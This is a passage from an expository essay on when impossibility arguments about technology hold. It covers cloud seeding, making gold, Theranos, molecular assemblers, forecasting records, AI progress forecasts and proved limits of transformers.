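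Cloud seeding, which dates from 1946, is closer to his guess about smoke than to Dyrenforth's bombs. Cloud droplets can stay liquid well below freezing. At −10 °C, air that is just saturated for liquid water holds about 10 per cent more vapour than air in equilibrium with ice, so an ice crystal in such a cloud grows while the droplets around it evaporate. An aircraft creates the first crystals by scattering dry ice or silver iodide, which has a structure similar to ice, and the crystals grow until they are heavy enough to fall.

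Evidence that cloud seeding adds much rain has been hard to get because nobody knows how much would have fallen without it. The Texas Water Resources Institute (1994) wrote that by the late 1970s few experts agreed on whether seeding was scientifically valid. The clearest demonstration came in Idaho in 2017, when radar showed lines of snow along the seeding aircraft's track. Researchers estimated that three flights each produced between about 120,000 and 340,000 cubic metres of water.

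Cloud seeding can sometimes increase precipitation from a suitable cloud. Dyrenforth wanted rain from a clear sky over dry land, a goal Newcomb compared to making high tide in New York Harbor with dynamite. Seeding cannot produce rain in those conditions because it doesn't add moisture or cool the air.

### Gold from other elements

Alchemists tried for well over a thousand years to turn base metals into gold. Chemical reactions rearrange the outer electrons of atoms, which involves a few electronvolts per atom. But an atom is gold only if its nucleus has 79 protons. Lead has 82, and removing even one takes about 8 million electronvolts, more than a million times what any furnace or acid can supply.

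Nuclear reactions do reach such energies. According to Jowett (2025), in *Alchemy by pure light*, physicists at Harvard first made gold with a particle accelerator in 1940, by bombarding mercury with fast neutrons. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva makes gold as a by-product. When two lead nuclei narrowly miss each other at almost the speed of light, the electric field of one hits the other as a pulse of light, which can knock out three protons.

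CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* reports a peak rate of about 89,000 gold nuclei a second at one of its detectors. At that rate, making a gram would take about a billion years. Between 2015 and 2018 the four main experiments together made 86 billion nuclei, which weigh 29 trillionths of a gram in total. The nuclei hit the wall of the beam pipe almost at once and broke up. Most would have decayed within minutes anyway, because a lead nucleus must also lose eight neutrons to become ordinary gold, and the collisions usually produce heavier, unstable versions. Jowett adds that the purified lead costs more by weight than gold.

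Marathon Fusion, a San Francisco company, thinks it can make gold profitably in fusion plants. A plant that burns deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, has to breed its own tritium. Each fusion uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which can make one new tritium nucleus by striking lithium. Some neutrons are always lost, so designers add a layer of material, commonly lead or beryllium, in which a fast neutron knocks out a second one. In *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons*, Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi (2025) propose using mercury-198 for this layer. This isotope makes up a tenth of natural mercury. When it loses a neutron it becomes mercury-197, which decays into ordinary gold with a half-life of 64 hours.

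Making gold this way takes neutrons of at least 9 million electronvolts. Nuclear reactors produce very few of those, but every deuterium–tritium fusion releases a neutron of 14 million electronvolts. In the company's simulation, a plant makes about 2 tonnes of gold a year for each gigawatt of heat, or roughly one gold atom for every two fusions. At $100,000 a kilogram, this gold would sell for $200 million, somewhat more than the $175 million that Rutkowski and colleagues expect from the electricity, though no fusion plant yet sells electricity.

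The company's later estimates are less convincing. Parisi and Azad (2026), in *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors*, calculate that more intense neutron sources could convert nearly all natural mercury, and value the world's extractable mercury at about $174 trillion. They apply today's gold price to more than a million tonnes of new gold, although mines produce under 4,000 tonnes a year.

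In October 2026 Marathon Fusion (2026) announced that it had made stable gold from mercury in September, "beating CERN's record by a factor of 10". EconoTimes' *Marathon Fusion Claims Mercury-to-Gold Test, but Gives No Yield* (2026) points out that the company did not say which record it meant. If it meant the peak rate at one detector, making a gram at ten times that rate would still take about a hundred million years.

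The old verdict holds for chemistry, which will never make gold. Physicists made it by other means more than eighty years ago, but nobody has made it at a profit. Nineteenth-century chemists made the broader claim that elements never change into one another. They had good reason to treat this as a law of nature, because it had survived every reaction they could perform, but it holds only for chemical reactions.

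### Hundreds of tests from one finger-prick

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and later promised a full range of laboratory tests from a few drops of blood. Specialists objected mainly to the amount of blood and to where it came from.

Dividing 100 microlitres of blood, a few drops, among 200 tests leaves half a microlitre for each. Hospital analysers typically use 2 to 30 microlitres per test, and the same sample may have to go through several machines that work on different principles. Diluting the blood provides enough volume for more tests but lowers every concentration, sometimes below the range in which the machine is reliable.

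For many substances this is an engineering difficulty, not a law of nature. Troponin, a protein that doctors measure to detect heart attacks, may be present at only 10 trillionths of a gram per millilitre. Half a microlitre still contains about 125,000 molecules, enough in principle to count to within 0.3 per cent. For a few tests the limit is absolute. A patient with a dangerous blood infection may have only one bacterium per millilitre, so about nine in ten finger-prick samples would contain none for any instrument to detect. Doctors might still diagnose the infection from something more plentiful, such as the body's response to it.

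Blood from a fingertip also differs from blood from a vein. Squeezing the finger mixes in fluid from the surrounding tissue and bursts red cells, which are full of potassium. If one cell in a hundred bursts, the potassium reading rises by about 0.8 millimoles per litre, more than half the width of the normal range. In a study published in 2015, Meaghan Bond and Rebecca Richards-Kortum of Rice University compared six successive drops from a single prick in each of 11 donors. Haemoglobin varied up to 3.4 times as much between drops as in blood from a vein. The extra variation disappeared only when they averaged over 60 to 100 microlitres, the whole of a typical finger-prick sample.

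Theranos's own machine, the Edison, was a small pipetting robot that could run only immunoassays, tests in which antibodies bind to the substance being measured. In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that at the end of 2014 Theranos was using the Edison for about 15 of the more than 240 tests it sold. Theranos ran the rest on commercial machines, using diluted finger-prick samples for some and blood from a vein for others. In 2016 it voided two years of Edison results. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in January 2022.

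The fraud shows that Theranos had not reached the goal, but it does not show that the goal is impossible. Hospitals have screened newborn babies for dozens of disorders from a few dried drops of heel blood since the 1990s. In 2023 a Stanford group measured thousands of proteins, fats and other molecules in 10-microlitre samples. Such research measurements mostly show whether a substance has gone up or down, but a doctor needs a figure accurate enough to compare with a fixed threshold. American regulators have also approved a device that collects finger-prick blood for a short list of routine tests. Nobody appears to have combined these methods to produce hundreds of results that a doctor could rely on.

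### Molecular assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers, machines that would build objects by guiding chemical reactions with atomic precision. Some would be able to copy themselves. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines could not work.

Smalley pictured an assembler that picks up atoms and puts them in place one at a time. A reaction involves perhaps five to fifteen atoms in a space about a nanometre across. To control it, the machine would need a finger for each atom, and because fingers are made of atoms too, they would not all fit. He called this the fat fingers problem. He also described a sticky fingers problem, since an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes his conclusion that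 putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

The two men's exchange of letters appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News* as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). Drexler called the fingers a straw man. He had proposed positioning whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and so need no holding. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines of living cells, do precise chemistry without fingers. He also quoted Smalley's own remark that when scientists call something impossible, "they're probably wrong".

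Smalley treated the question of fingers as settled and argued that an assembler faces a dilemma. If it uses something like enzymes, it needs water, and then it cannot make silicon, steel or anything else that living things cannot make. If it works without water, it needs a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries". This argument is better than his first because he listed the alternatives and gave a reason against each. But he overstated enzymes' need for water. Alexander Klibanov and colleagues had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water.

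Drexler chose the dry option. In his factories, conveyors and positioning arms would bring molecules together, and chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site would replace the solvent. Holding the molecules in the right position would also prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. For well-chosen reactants he expected millions of operations a second with very few errors, and he referred Smalley to the calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*.

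Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but not the one you want. The atoms have to move along a particular path through a many-dimensional space, and he thought this needed a large, flexible structure around them, "something very much like an enzyme". He suspected that the list of reactions that would work reliably by position alone was "very, very short". Experiments could test that claim, but neither man had experimental results. Smalley ended by treating Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a concession that the idea could not work, which does not follow.

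The New Atlantis, a magazine of technology and politics, judged soon afterwards that no scientific case against Drexler's version had succeeded. But in 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council found that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately such systems would work, and it recommended experiments.

Nobody has built a molecular assembler of the kind Drexler described, though there has been some progress. In 2003 a group in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, which showed that atoms sticking to the tool does not always prevent it from placing them. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a molecule that travels along a track and joins amino acids in order, but it works in solution and takes hours to form each bond. Both are a long way from a factory. Still, nobody has proved an assembler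 impossible, or spent close to what a serious attempt to build one would cost.

### What keeps these verdicts standing

The results look different when the goals are written out separately.

| Goal | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that gives out more energy than it takes in | Ruled out | A law that covers every machine |
| Rain from a clear sky by sound | Ruled out | Sound does not cool air |
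| More rain or snow from a suitable cloud | Reached in some conditions | Seeding supplies ice crystals |
| Gold by chemical reaction | Ruled out | Chemistry leaves nuclei alone |
| Gold by any means | Reached in 1940 | Nuclear reactions |
| Gold at a profit | Not reached | Cost |
| Hundreds of reliable tests from a finger-prick | Not reached | Several obstacles, most of them practical |
| An assembler with a finger for every atom | Ruled out, as both sides agree | No room for the fingers |
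| An assembler of any kind | Not reached, and hardly attempted | Nobody knows which reactions would work |

Only the verdict on perpetual motion, in the first row, rules out a goal whatever the method. The others rule out reaching a goal by a particular method, so they are safe even if someone succeeds by another.

A scientific law reliably supports a verdict of impossibility only under conditions in which people have tested it. The chemists' law that elements never change had held in every laboratory, but only at the energies of chemical reactions. Energy conservation has held in those reactions and in nuclear ones, where physicists had specific reasons to expect it to fail. An expert who cites a law to rule out a technology should be able to say whether anyone has tested that law under the conditions the technology would use.

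Verdicts that have held only because nobody has yet reached the goal are much less secure. Failure after a long search by many competent people is real evidence of impossibility, as it was for the French Academy, but one dishonest company's attempt is not such a search, and there has been none for assemblers either. Assemblers are now in a position somewhat like that of the person-carrying aeroplane in 1900. Birds proved that flight was physically possible, as ribosomes prove that a molecular machine can build to a plan. Samuel Langley had flown unmanned steam-powered models in 1896, but nobody had yet made a controlled, powered flight in an aeroplane. Given this resemblance, the absence of assemblers so far is only weak evidence that Smalley was right, though the resemblance does not show that assemblers will succeed.

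## How often such arguments failed, and what can be counted

Most of the impossibility claims that people still quote turned out wrong, but people quote them largely because they were wrong. The table below lists the historical claims by date, with each one coded strictly or loosely.

The strict coding includes a claim only if its wording is undisputed, it called the goal impossible with anything then known, and it argued this from a limit on one route. This excludes forecasts of slow progress, statements about one country's industry, and conclusions drawn by readers rather than the author. The loose coding adds these and any other discouraging verdict on a goal, whatever its basis. Four entries fit neither coding because nobody in them concluded from the limit that the goal was out of reach. "Years" is the time from the claim until somebody reached the goal.

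| Claim | Limit shown | Closure premise | Outcome | Years | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Academy, 1775: no perpetual motion | Mechanics, later a general law | Not needed | Upheld | – | Loose |
| French Academy, 1775: no squaring the circle | Long failure, later a proof for ruler and compass | Not needed once the goal names the tools | Upheld | – | Loose |
| Nineteenth-century chemists: elements never change | None seen in any chemical reaction | Assumed | Overturned | Decades | Loose |
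| Comte, 1835: nobody can ever know the chemistry of the stars | None calculated | Assumed | Overturned | About 25 | Loose |
| Abbe, 1878: microscopes on a different principle will fail | Diffraction, sound | Nearly stated | Overturned | 122, with visible light | Loose |
| LeConte, 1888: flying machines "physically impossible" | Weight of birds, wrong for machines | Argued | Overturned | 15 | Strict |
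| Newcomb, 1891: explosions cannot bring rain | Sound does not cool air | Not needed | Upheld | – | Loose |
| Newcomb, 1901: no process can reveal a single molecule | Diffraction, sound | Assumed | Overturned | 88 | Strict |
| Newcomb, 1901: carrying a man by air needs a new metal or force | Square-cube law, sound but unfinished | Assumed | Overturned | 2 | Strict |
| Chanute, 1904: aeroplanes must stay small | Square-cube law | Assumed | Overturned | Decades | Loose |
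| Haber, 1905: ammonia equilibrium "unfavorable" | Equilibrium, sound | None | Goal reached | 4 | Neither |
| New York Times, 1920: rockets cannot work in a vacuum | Mistaken physics | Not needed | Overturned | Already wrong | Loose |
| Bickerton, 1926: reaching the Moon "basically impossible" | Right sum, wrong test | Assumed | Overturned | 33 | Strict |
| Von Neumann, 1932, as others read him: no hidden variables | Theorem, sound | Added by readers | Overturned | 20 | Loose |
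| Rutherford, 1933: atomic power is "moonshine" | Proton beams, sound | Depends on the version | Overturned | 9 | Loose |
| Woolley, 1936: space rockets "essentially impracticable" | General difficulties | Assumed | Overturned | 21 | Loose |
| Campbell, 1941: a million tons to bring a pound back from the Moon | Right equation, bad flight plan | Assumed | Overturned | 28 | Loose |
| German army, 1942: purer carbon "practically impossible" | Boron in the available graphite | Assumed | Overturned in America | Already wrong | Loose |
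| Bush, 1945: long-range atomic rocket impossible "for many years" | Lack of know-how | None | Goal reached | 12 | Loose |
| Coleman and Mandula, 1967, as others read them: the symmetries cannot mix | Theorem, sound | Assumed | Overturned | 4 to 7 | Loose |
| Levinthal, 1969: proteins cannot fold by random search | Size of the search, sound | Rejected | Limit stands | – | Neither |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969: layered perceptrons look "sterile" | One-layer theorem, sound | Conjectured | Overturned | 17 | Loose |
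| McGrath and Solter, 1984: cloning mammals "biologically impossible" | One kind of egg, misread | Assumed | Overturned | 2 | Strict |
| Hut, 1997: winning at Go may take a hundred years | Size of the search | None | Goal reached | 19 | Loose |
| Hardness proofs, 1998: no fast method for every protein sequence | Depends on a common belief | None | Limit stands | – | Neither |
| Smalley, 2001: molecular assemblers cannot work | Fingers, sound for one design | Argued | Open | – | Strict |
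| Filippone, 2007: no pedalled helicopter can win the prize | Power needed, set too high | Not needed | Overturned | 6 | Loose |
| Critics of Theranos: no full range of tests from a finger-prick | Mostly practical | Partly argued | Open | – | Loose |
| Sceptics about gold: no profit in making it | Cost | Not argued | Open | – | Loose |
| Matrix barrier, 2015: one class of analyses stops at 2.3078 | Theorem, sound | None | Limit stands, another method went lower | 11 | Neither |
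| Matrix lower bound, 2026: no circuit beats 9/4 | Covers every arithmetic circuit | Not needed | Upheld | – | Loose |

The strict coding has six claims, of which five are overturned and one, Smalley's, is open. The loose coding includes those six and has 27 in total, of which 20 are overturned, four are upheld and three are open.

Even the five strict failures went wrong in different ways. LeConte's limit didn't apply to machines, Bickerton tested the wrong thing, and McGrath and Solter attributed to the nucleus an effect caused by the egg. Only Newcomb's two arguments, both from the same magazine article, relied on a sound law but overlooked a route. Rutherford's would be a third if the most sweeping report of his speech is accurate.

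None of these fractions is a failure rate, because that would require a list of all the arguments that experts made, and nobody has one. The number of cases also depends on how one splits them. Counting Newcomb's article once instead of twice reduces the strict failures from five to four. Anyone who codes an old argument also already knows whether it proved wrong, which makes it tempting to read a vague sentence as a categorical one.

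The five strict failures took between 2 and 88 years to be discovered, with a median of 15. Smalley's argument is 25 years old, so it is too early to call it a success, but we can't assume it will eventually fail.

### What memory does to the count

Suppose that experts make 1,000 single-route impossibility arguments and that later work overturns 100 of them. Suppose also that people remember half of the overturned arguments, because they make good stories, but only 2 per cent of the 900 that held. People then remember 50 overturned arguments and 18 that held, so 74 per cent of the arguments they remember failed, compared with 10 per cent of all those made.

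By coincidence, 20 of the 27 loosely coded claims in the table also come to 74 per cent, or odds of about 2.8 to 1. That figure alone is a poor guide to how often all such arguments failed. The odds of failure among all arguments are 2.8 to 1 divided by how many times likelier people are to remember a failed argument than a successful one.

| How much likelier people are to remember an overturned argument | True share overturned, if 74% of remembered ones are |
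|---|---|
| Equally likely | 74% |
| 5 times | 36% |
| 25 times | 10% |
| 100 times | 3% |

Nobody seems to have measured this factor for impossibility arguments. Adding more famous cases wouldn't help, because they would all have been selected in the same way.

### Surveys that fixed their questions first

Collecting predictions before anyone knows the outcome avoids this problem. An early attempt was Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They approached about 150 experts, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Six panels covered subjects such as scientific breakthroughs, automation and space, and each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. Between rounds the experts saw a summary of the group's answers and some of the reasons behind them, but they never met to argue. This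 procedure is called the Delphi method.

For each development, the experts gave the year by which it had an even chance of happening, and "never" was a permitted answer. The median answer was "never" for a military force on the Moon and for a strategic fleet in orbit round the Sun. The space panel's results seem to be listed in order of date, which would add four more "never" answers, including a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions and a pill that protects against radiation. Sixty-two years later, nobody has done any of the six. The panel seems to have thought nobody would pay for most of them, so they are weak evidence about arguments from physical limits.

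Some verdicts of "cannot be done" never reached the published forecasts. The weapons panel proposed 58 systems, and the researchers dropped 26 because most members thought them either infeasible or ineffective. A study of impossibility claims would need these verdicts, but the report doesn't separate the two reasons.

One of the recorded minority opinions is a single-route argument. The panel's median date for correcting some hereditary defects by changing genes was 2000. A minority thought it would come later or never, because doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, and to reach it they would first have to learn to grow embryos outside the womb. This argument depended on the premise that treatment after birth would not work. In 2000, doctors in Paris reported treating babies with an inherited immune disorder by adding a working gene to their bone-marrow cells.

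The experts' forecasts also depended heavily on how the goal was worded. Gordon and Helmer first asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then changed the goal to a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The upper quartile, the date by which three-quarters of the experts expected success, fell to 2025. When they explained that "comprehends" meant only being able to answer the printed questions, it fell to 2000, with a median of 1990. The experts became far more optimistic once the goal was something one could observe, and in this case too optimistic, since no machine could do it in 2000.

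### Forecasters who expected too much

The same experts were also too optimistic about much else. Gordon and Helmer used their answers to describe a 1984 with a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. By 2000, people would have landed on Mars, fusion would be supplying power, and doctors would be able to immunise people against bacterial and viral diseases in general. None of this has happened. The panels did better on nearer-term medical advances, and RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) mentions artificial organs and oral contraceptives among many predictions that came true.

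Japan has run similar surveys since 1971. The country's science-policy institute, NISTEP, later checked 530 of the 644 topics in the first one and found that 64 per cent had come about fully or in part. The choice of topics raised this figure, because the check covered everything the experts had expected before 1991 but included developments expected from 1992 on only if they had already happened. Counting the other 114 topics as failures would lower the share to 53 per cent, though that would be harsh on topics that were not yet due. In the institute's fifth survey, two decades after the first, experts wrongly expected a permanently crewed Moon base in the 2010s.

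The accuracy of technology predictions varies a good deal by field. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, reports that Richard Albright assessed 100 predictions for the year 2000 that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had published in 1967. He found that about 80 per cent of the predictions on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field.

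In *Futurist predictions*, Luu rates the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions as 7 per cent accurate and attributes his errors partly to his assumption that exponential trends must continue. In a 1999 Pew poll, 81 per cent of Americans expected a cure for cancer by 2025, according to Axios' *Prognosticating in 1999* (2026).

In several of these records, therefore, answering "not by then" to every prediction would have scored respectably. This doesn't vindicate impossibility arguments, because a technology that arrives late was still possible. But it makes a list of sceptics who were wrong a weaker reply to any sceptic, since an equally long list of disappointed enthusiasts is easy to compile.

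None of these studies isolates single-route arguments. They score predictions that something will happen by a date, and mostly don't record whether a doubter had a limit in mind or had considered other routes. For a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, Mullins and the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 predictions from 17 documents and found 761 clear enough to check. Researchers could use a similar method for claims of impossibility. They would choose the journals and years first, extract every such claim, and have one group code the route and the closure premise before another group looks up what happened.

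### The predicted end of optical lithography

The closest thing to a study of route limits is Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994), which covers a single industry, chipmaking. Chipmakers print circuits by optical lithography, shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. From 1977 onwards, experts repeatedly predicted that this process would soon reach its limit. Henderson compared these predictions with how the machines later performed.

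The predictions rested on a close relative of Abbe's formula. The smallest feature that a machine can print is

*d* = *k*₁λ / NA

where λ and NA are again the wavelength and the numerical aperture, and *k*₁ is a constant that depends on the optics and the coating. In the late 1970s experts took *k*₁ as 1, the largest practical NA as 0.167 and the shortest usable wavelength as 240 nanometres. This gives a limit of 1.44 micrometres, or thousandths of a millimetre. Electron beams and X-rays have much shorter wavelengths, so people expected one or the other to take over.

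Although the figure for NA looks like a fact about lenses, it came partly from what customers wanted. A larger NA sharpens the image but also reduces the depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = *k*₂λ / NA²

With *k*₂ at 0.5 and *k*₁ at 1, the depth is 0.5/NA times the smallest feature. Chipmakers wanted the depth to be at least 3 times the smallest feature, because their wafers and machines were not precise enough for less. So NA could not exceed 0.5/3, or about 0.167.

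Then the chipmakers learned to work with a ratio of about 1, which allows an NA of 0.5 and features of 0.48 micrometres. The original estimate had assumed a machine with mirrors, but Nikon and Canon brought out better refracting lenses. Better coatings and process control reduced *k*₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. By the time Henderson wrote, the predicted limit had moved from 1.44 to about 0.2 micrometres, and industry experts again expected a successor to optical machines within three or four years. They were wrong again, as optical machines using a wavelength of 193 nanometres and water between the lens and the wafer eventually printed features of about 0.04 micrometres. Extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, took over the finest layers only around 2019.

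The formula was correct, but the experts had used the values of their day as if they were permanent, much as the helicopter studies had with rotor size. Henderson suggests that years of steady improvement had made these assumptions so familiar that people no longer noticed them.

This is good evidence that route limits can be less firm than they look, but it doesn't test closure premises, because the experts never said that smaller circuits were impossible and had two other routes ready. Henderson gathered costs and sales for every commercial development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. But she studied this technology because it had outlived its predicted limits, so her study can't show how often such limits fail.

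The study also raises a problem with counting upheld impossibility arguments, since some may have survived because people believed them. Companies invest where they expect progress, and IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. If the rest of the industry had followed, optical machines might have stopped improving, and the predicted limit would have seemed correct.

### Forecasts about AI

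Recent forecasts of AI have mostly underestimated its progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months took between six and eighteen.

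The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 per cent by September. He thinks one of his mistakes was to underrate small gains at the bottom of a scale. Such scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20.

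But most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that grades the "loudest" public predictions about AI, had settled five by August 2026. Only one had come true, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses came from the heads of AI companies, the one group that Todd also found too optimistic, so this record conflicts less with Todd's than it seems to. The sample is also small and was chosen for boldness.

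Todd's forecasts are far more numerous but not independent. Nearly all of them depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, so dozens of forecasts failed together, which is closer to one large surprise than to dozens of small ones. The RAND panels expected too much of space travel in 1964, while experts in 2024 expected too little of AI, so forecasters have no constant bias that one could subtract.

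### What one refuted route should do to a forecast

Without a failure rate to go by, a forecaster can still work out how much a particular refutation matters. Suppose that a goal has several routes with chances *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and that these are independent, so that the fate of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

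If five independent routes each have a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. Proving that one of them cannot work lowers that chance only to 59 per cent. With three routes at 60, 10 and 10 per cent, the chance is almost the same at 68 per cent, but ruling out the first lowers it to 19 per cent.

The drop always equals the chance that the refuted route would have succeeded while all the others failed. That is 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 8 points, in the first example, and 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 49 points, in the second. A critic who refutes the leading approach to a goal can therefore have a strong case that the goal is unlikely to be reached. To conclude that it is impossible, the critic also needs the closure premise, which sets every other route's chance of success to zero.

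Real routes are seldom independent. Aeroplanes, helicopters and machines with flapping wings all needed an engine that was light for its power. Suppose five routes share one such requirement, which has a 50 per cent chance of being met. If it is met, each route has a 40 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. If it is not, they all fail. Each route still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46 per cent, instead of the 67 per cent it would be if the routes were independent. How one route's failure changes the chance that another will work depends on why it failed.

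| Why the first of the five routes failed | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| A reason peculiar to that route | 46% | 44% |
| Unknown | 46% | 33% |
| The shared requirement cannot be met | 46% | 0% |

The middle row follows from Bayes's rule. A failure is more likely if the requirement cannot be met, so an unexplained failure lowers the chance that it can be met from 50 to 37.5 per cent. If it can be met, the chance that at least one of the other four succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 per cent. Multiplying the two chances gives 33 per cent.

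The reason a route fails matters more than the failure itself, because other routes may not share the problem. Rutherford's calculation was correct, but it depended on the charge of his protons, so it should hardly have lowered anyone's estimate of the chance that a route using neutrons, which have no charge, would work. If he had shown that nuclei contain no energy to release, he would have ruled out every route.

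Two corrections raise the estimate. First, the refutation may be wrong, as the lithography predictions were. If there is a one-in-five chance of that, the probability of success in the example with routes at 60, 10 and 10 per cent falls to 29 per cent instead of 19. Second, there may be a route that nobody has listed. If there is a 10 per cent chance that such a route exists and works, and the refutation is certain, the probability falls to 27 per cent instead of 19.

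Listing routes can also mislead, because anyone can inflate the total by splitting one route into several. Ten minor variants of a method, each with a 20 per cent chance of success and treated as independent, appear to give an 89 per cent chance that at least one works. If they all depend on the same doubtful idea, the true chance may be barely above 20 per cent.

### Many paths and past wonders

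The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described five paths to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field: artificial intelligence, software copies of human brains, biological enhancement of people, direct links between brains and computers, and better networks of people and machines. He argued that having several paths makes it more likely that at least one will succeed, and that superintelligence may still be reachable if one path is blocked. Some of these paths were already old ideas. In 1964, Gordon and Helmer's panels estimated an even chance that a link between brain and computer would extend human intelligence by 2010 or 2020.

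Bostrom's argument is valid, but how much it proves depends on how the chances are distributed among the five paths. He thought artificial intelligence was the most likely to reach superintelligence first, and had doubts about how far brain links and networks could go. This resembles the example with one large route and two small ones, where refuting the largest greatly weakens the overall case. The paths also overlap, since software copies of brains and artificial intelligence both need computers powerful enough to run a mind, and both assume that a computer can do what a brain does.

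More than a century earlier, Newcomb had attacked an argument that looks similar. He complained that people answered objections to the flying machine by saying "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". He thought this reasoning unsound when applied to "a wonder long sought and never found". He wrote that someone in 1800 trying to imagine the coming century would probably have listed flying machines but not the railway, the steamship, the telegraph or the telephone. People had not been seeking the wonders that arrived, so their arrival was no evidence that the long-sought ones would arrive too.

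He was right about the inference, even though the Wrights flew two years later. Past wonders are a sample of successes, and the calculation about memory shows how little we can learn from such a sample. Bostrom's argument is different because he named particular paths and gave reasons for each, which critics can dispute one at a time.

Newcomb's point about long searches can also be put into numbers. Suppose a goal has a 50 per cent chance of being possible and, if it is, each decade of effort has a 20 per cent chance of reaching it. After five decades without success, the chance it is possible falls to 0.8⁵/(0.8⁵ + 1), or 25 per cent. This result depends on the assumed 20 per cent chance of success per decade. Nearly all the people who had failed to fly over the centuries lacked a light engine, so their failures were weak evidence of what somebody with one could do.

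Newcomb ended his article by predicting that the progress of the twentieth century would follow "lines that no one can anticipate", which he meant as a warning to people who expected the airship. But his own verdict on flight depended on a complete list of the routes to it, and nobody can make such a list if progress is that unpredictable.

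## Proved limits of transformers and what chains of thought and tools change

Known routes for language models have multiplied quickly. In July 2022 two computer scientists proved a limit on what a transformer, the network behind such a model, can work out in one pass through its layers. Other researchers had already published a way around the limit, which was to have the model write out its working. In several later disputes, researchers have likewise shown that one way of using a model fails at some task, and people have then argued about whether the model or the way of using it is at fault.

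### How a transformer produces one token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set out how the network gets from a text to its next token:

1. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and adds another vector that encodes the token's position.
2. In each layer, a step called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from itself and the positions before it.
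3. A small network in the same layer then transforms the vector at each position separately.
4. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks one.

Attention weights come from scores that measure how relevant one position is to another. If position *j* has the score *s*ⱼ, its weight is e^(*s*ⱼ) divided by the sum of such terms over all positions, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. After the network produces a token, the program adds it to the text and runs the whole network again to get the next one.

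A computer can work on all the positions in a transformer layer at once, because each depends only on the layer below. This makes transformers fast to train. It also means that a longer text adds more work in parallel but no more steps in sequence. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers, so it processes a prompt in 96 rounds whether the prompt has ten tokens or two thousand.

### The limit on one pass

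In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of threshold gates, which work like the perceptron's threshold unit but only count how many inputs are 1. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if threshold circuits can solve it at a fixed depth, whatever the input's length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length.

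If the number of bits in each number inside a transformer grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, threshold circuits of fixed depth can add, multiply and divide those numbers, so they can reproduce one layer. Stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth fixed, so any problem that such a transformer solves exactly in one pass lies in TC⁰.

One example of this limit is a puzzle in which a ball starts under one of five cups, and the solver must work out where it ends up after a long written series of shuffles, each giving a new order for the cups. As *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) explains, David Barrington proved in the 1980s that problems of this kind are as hard as any in a class called NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer can solve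 the puzzle in one pass for series of every length.

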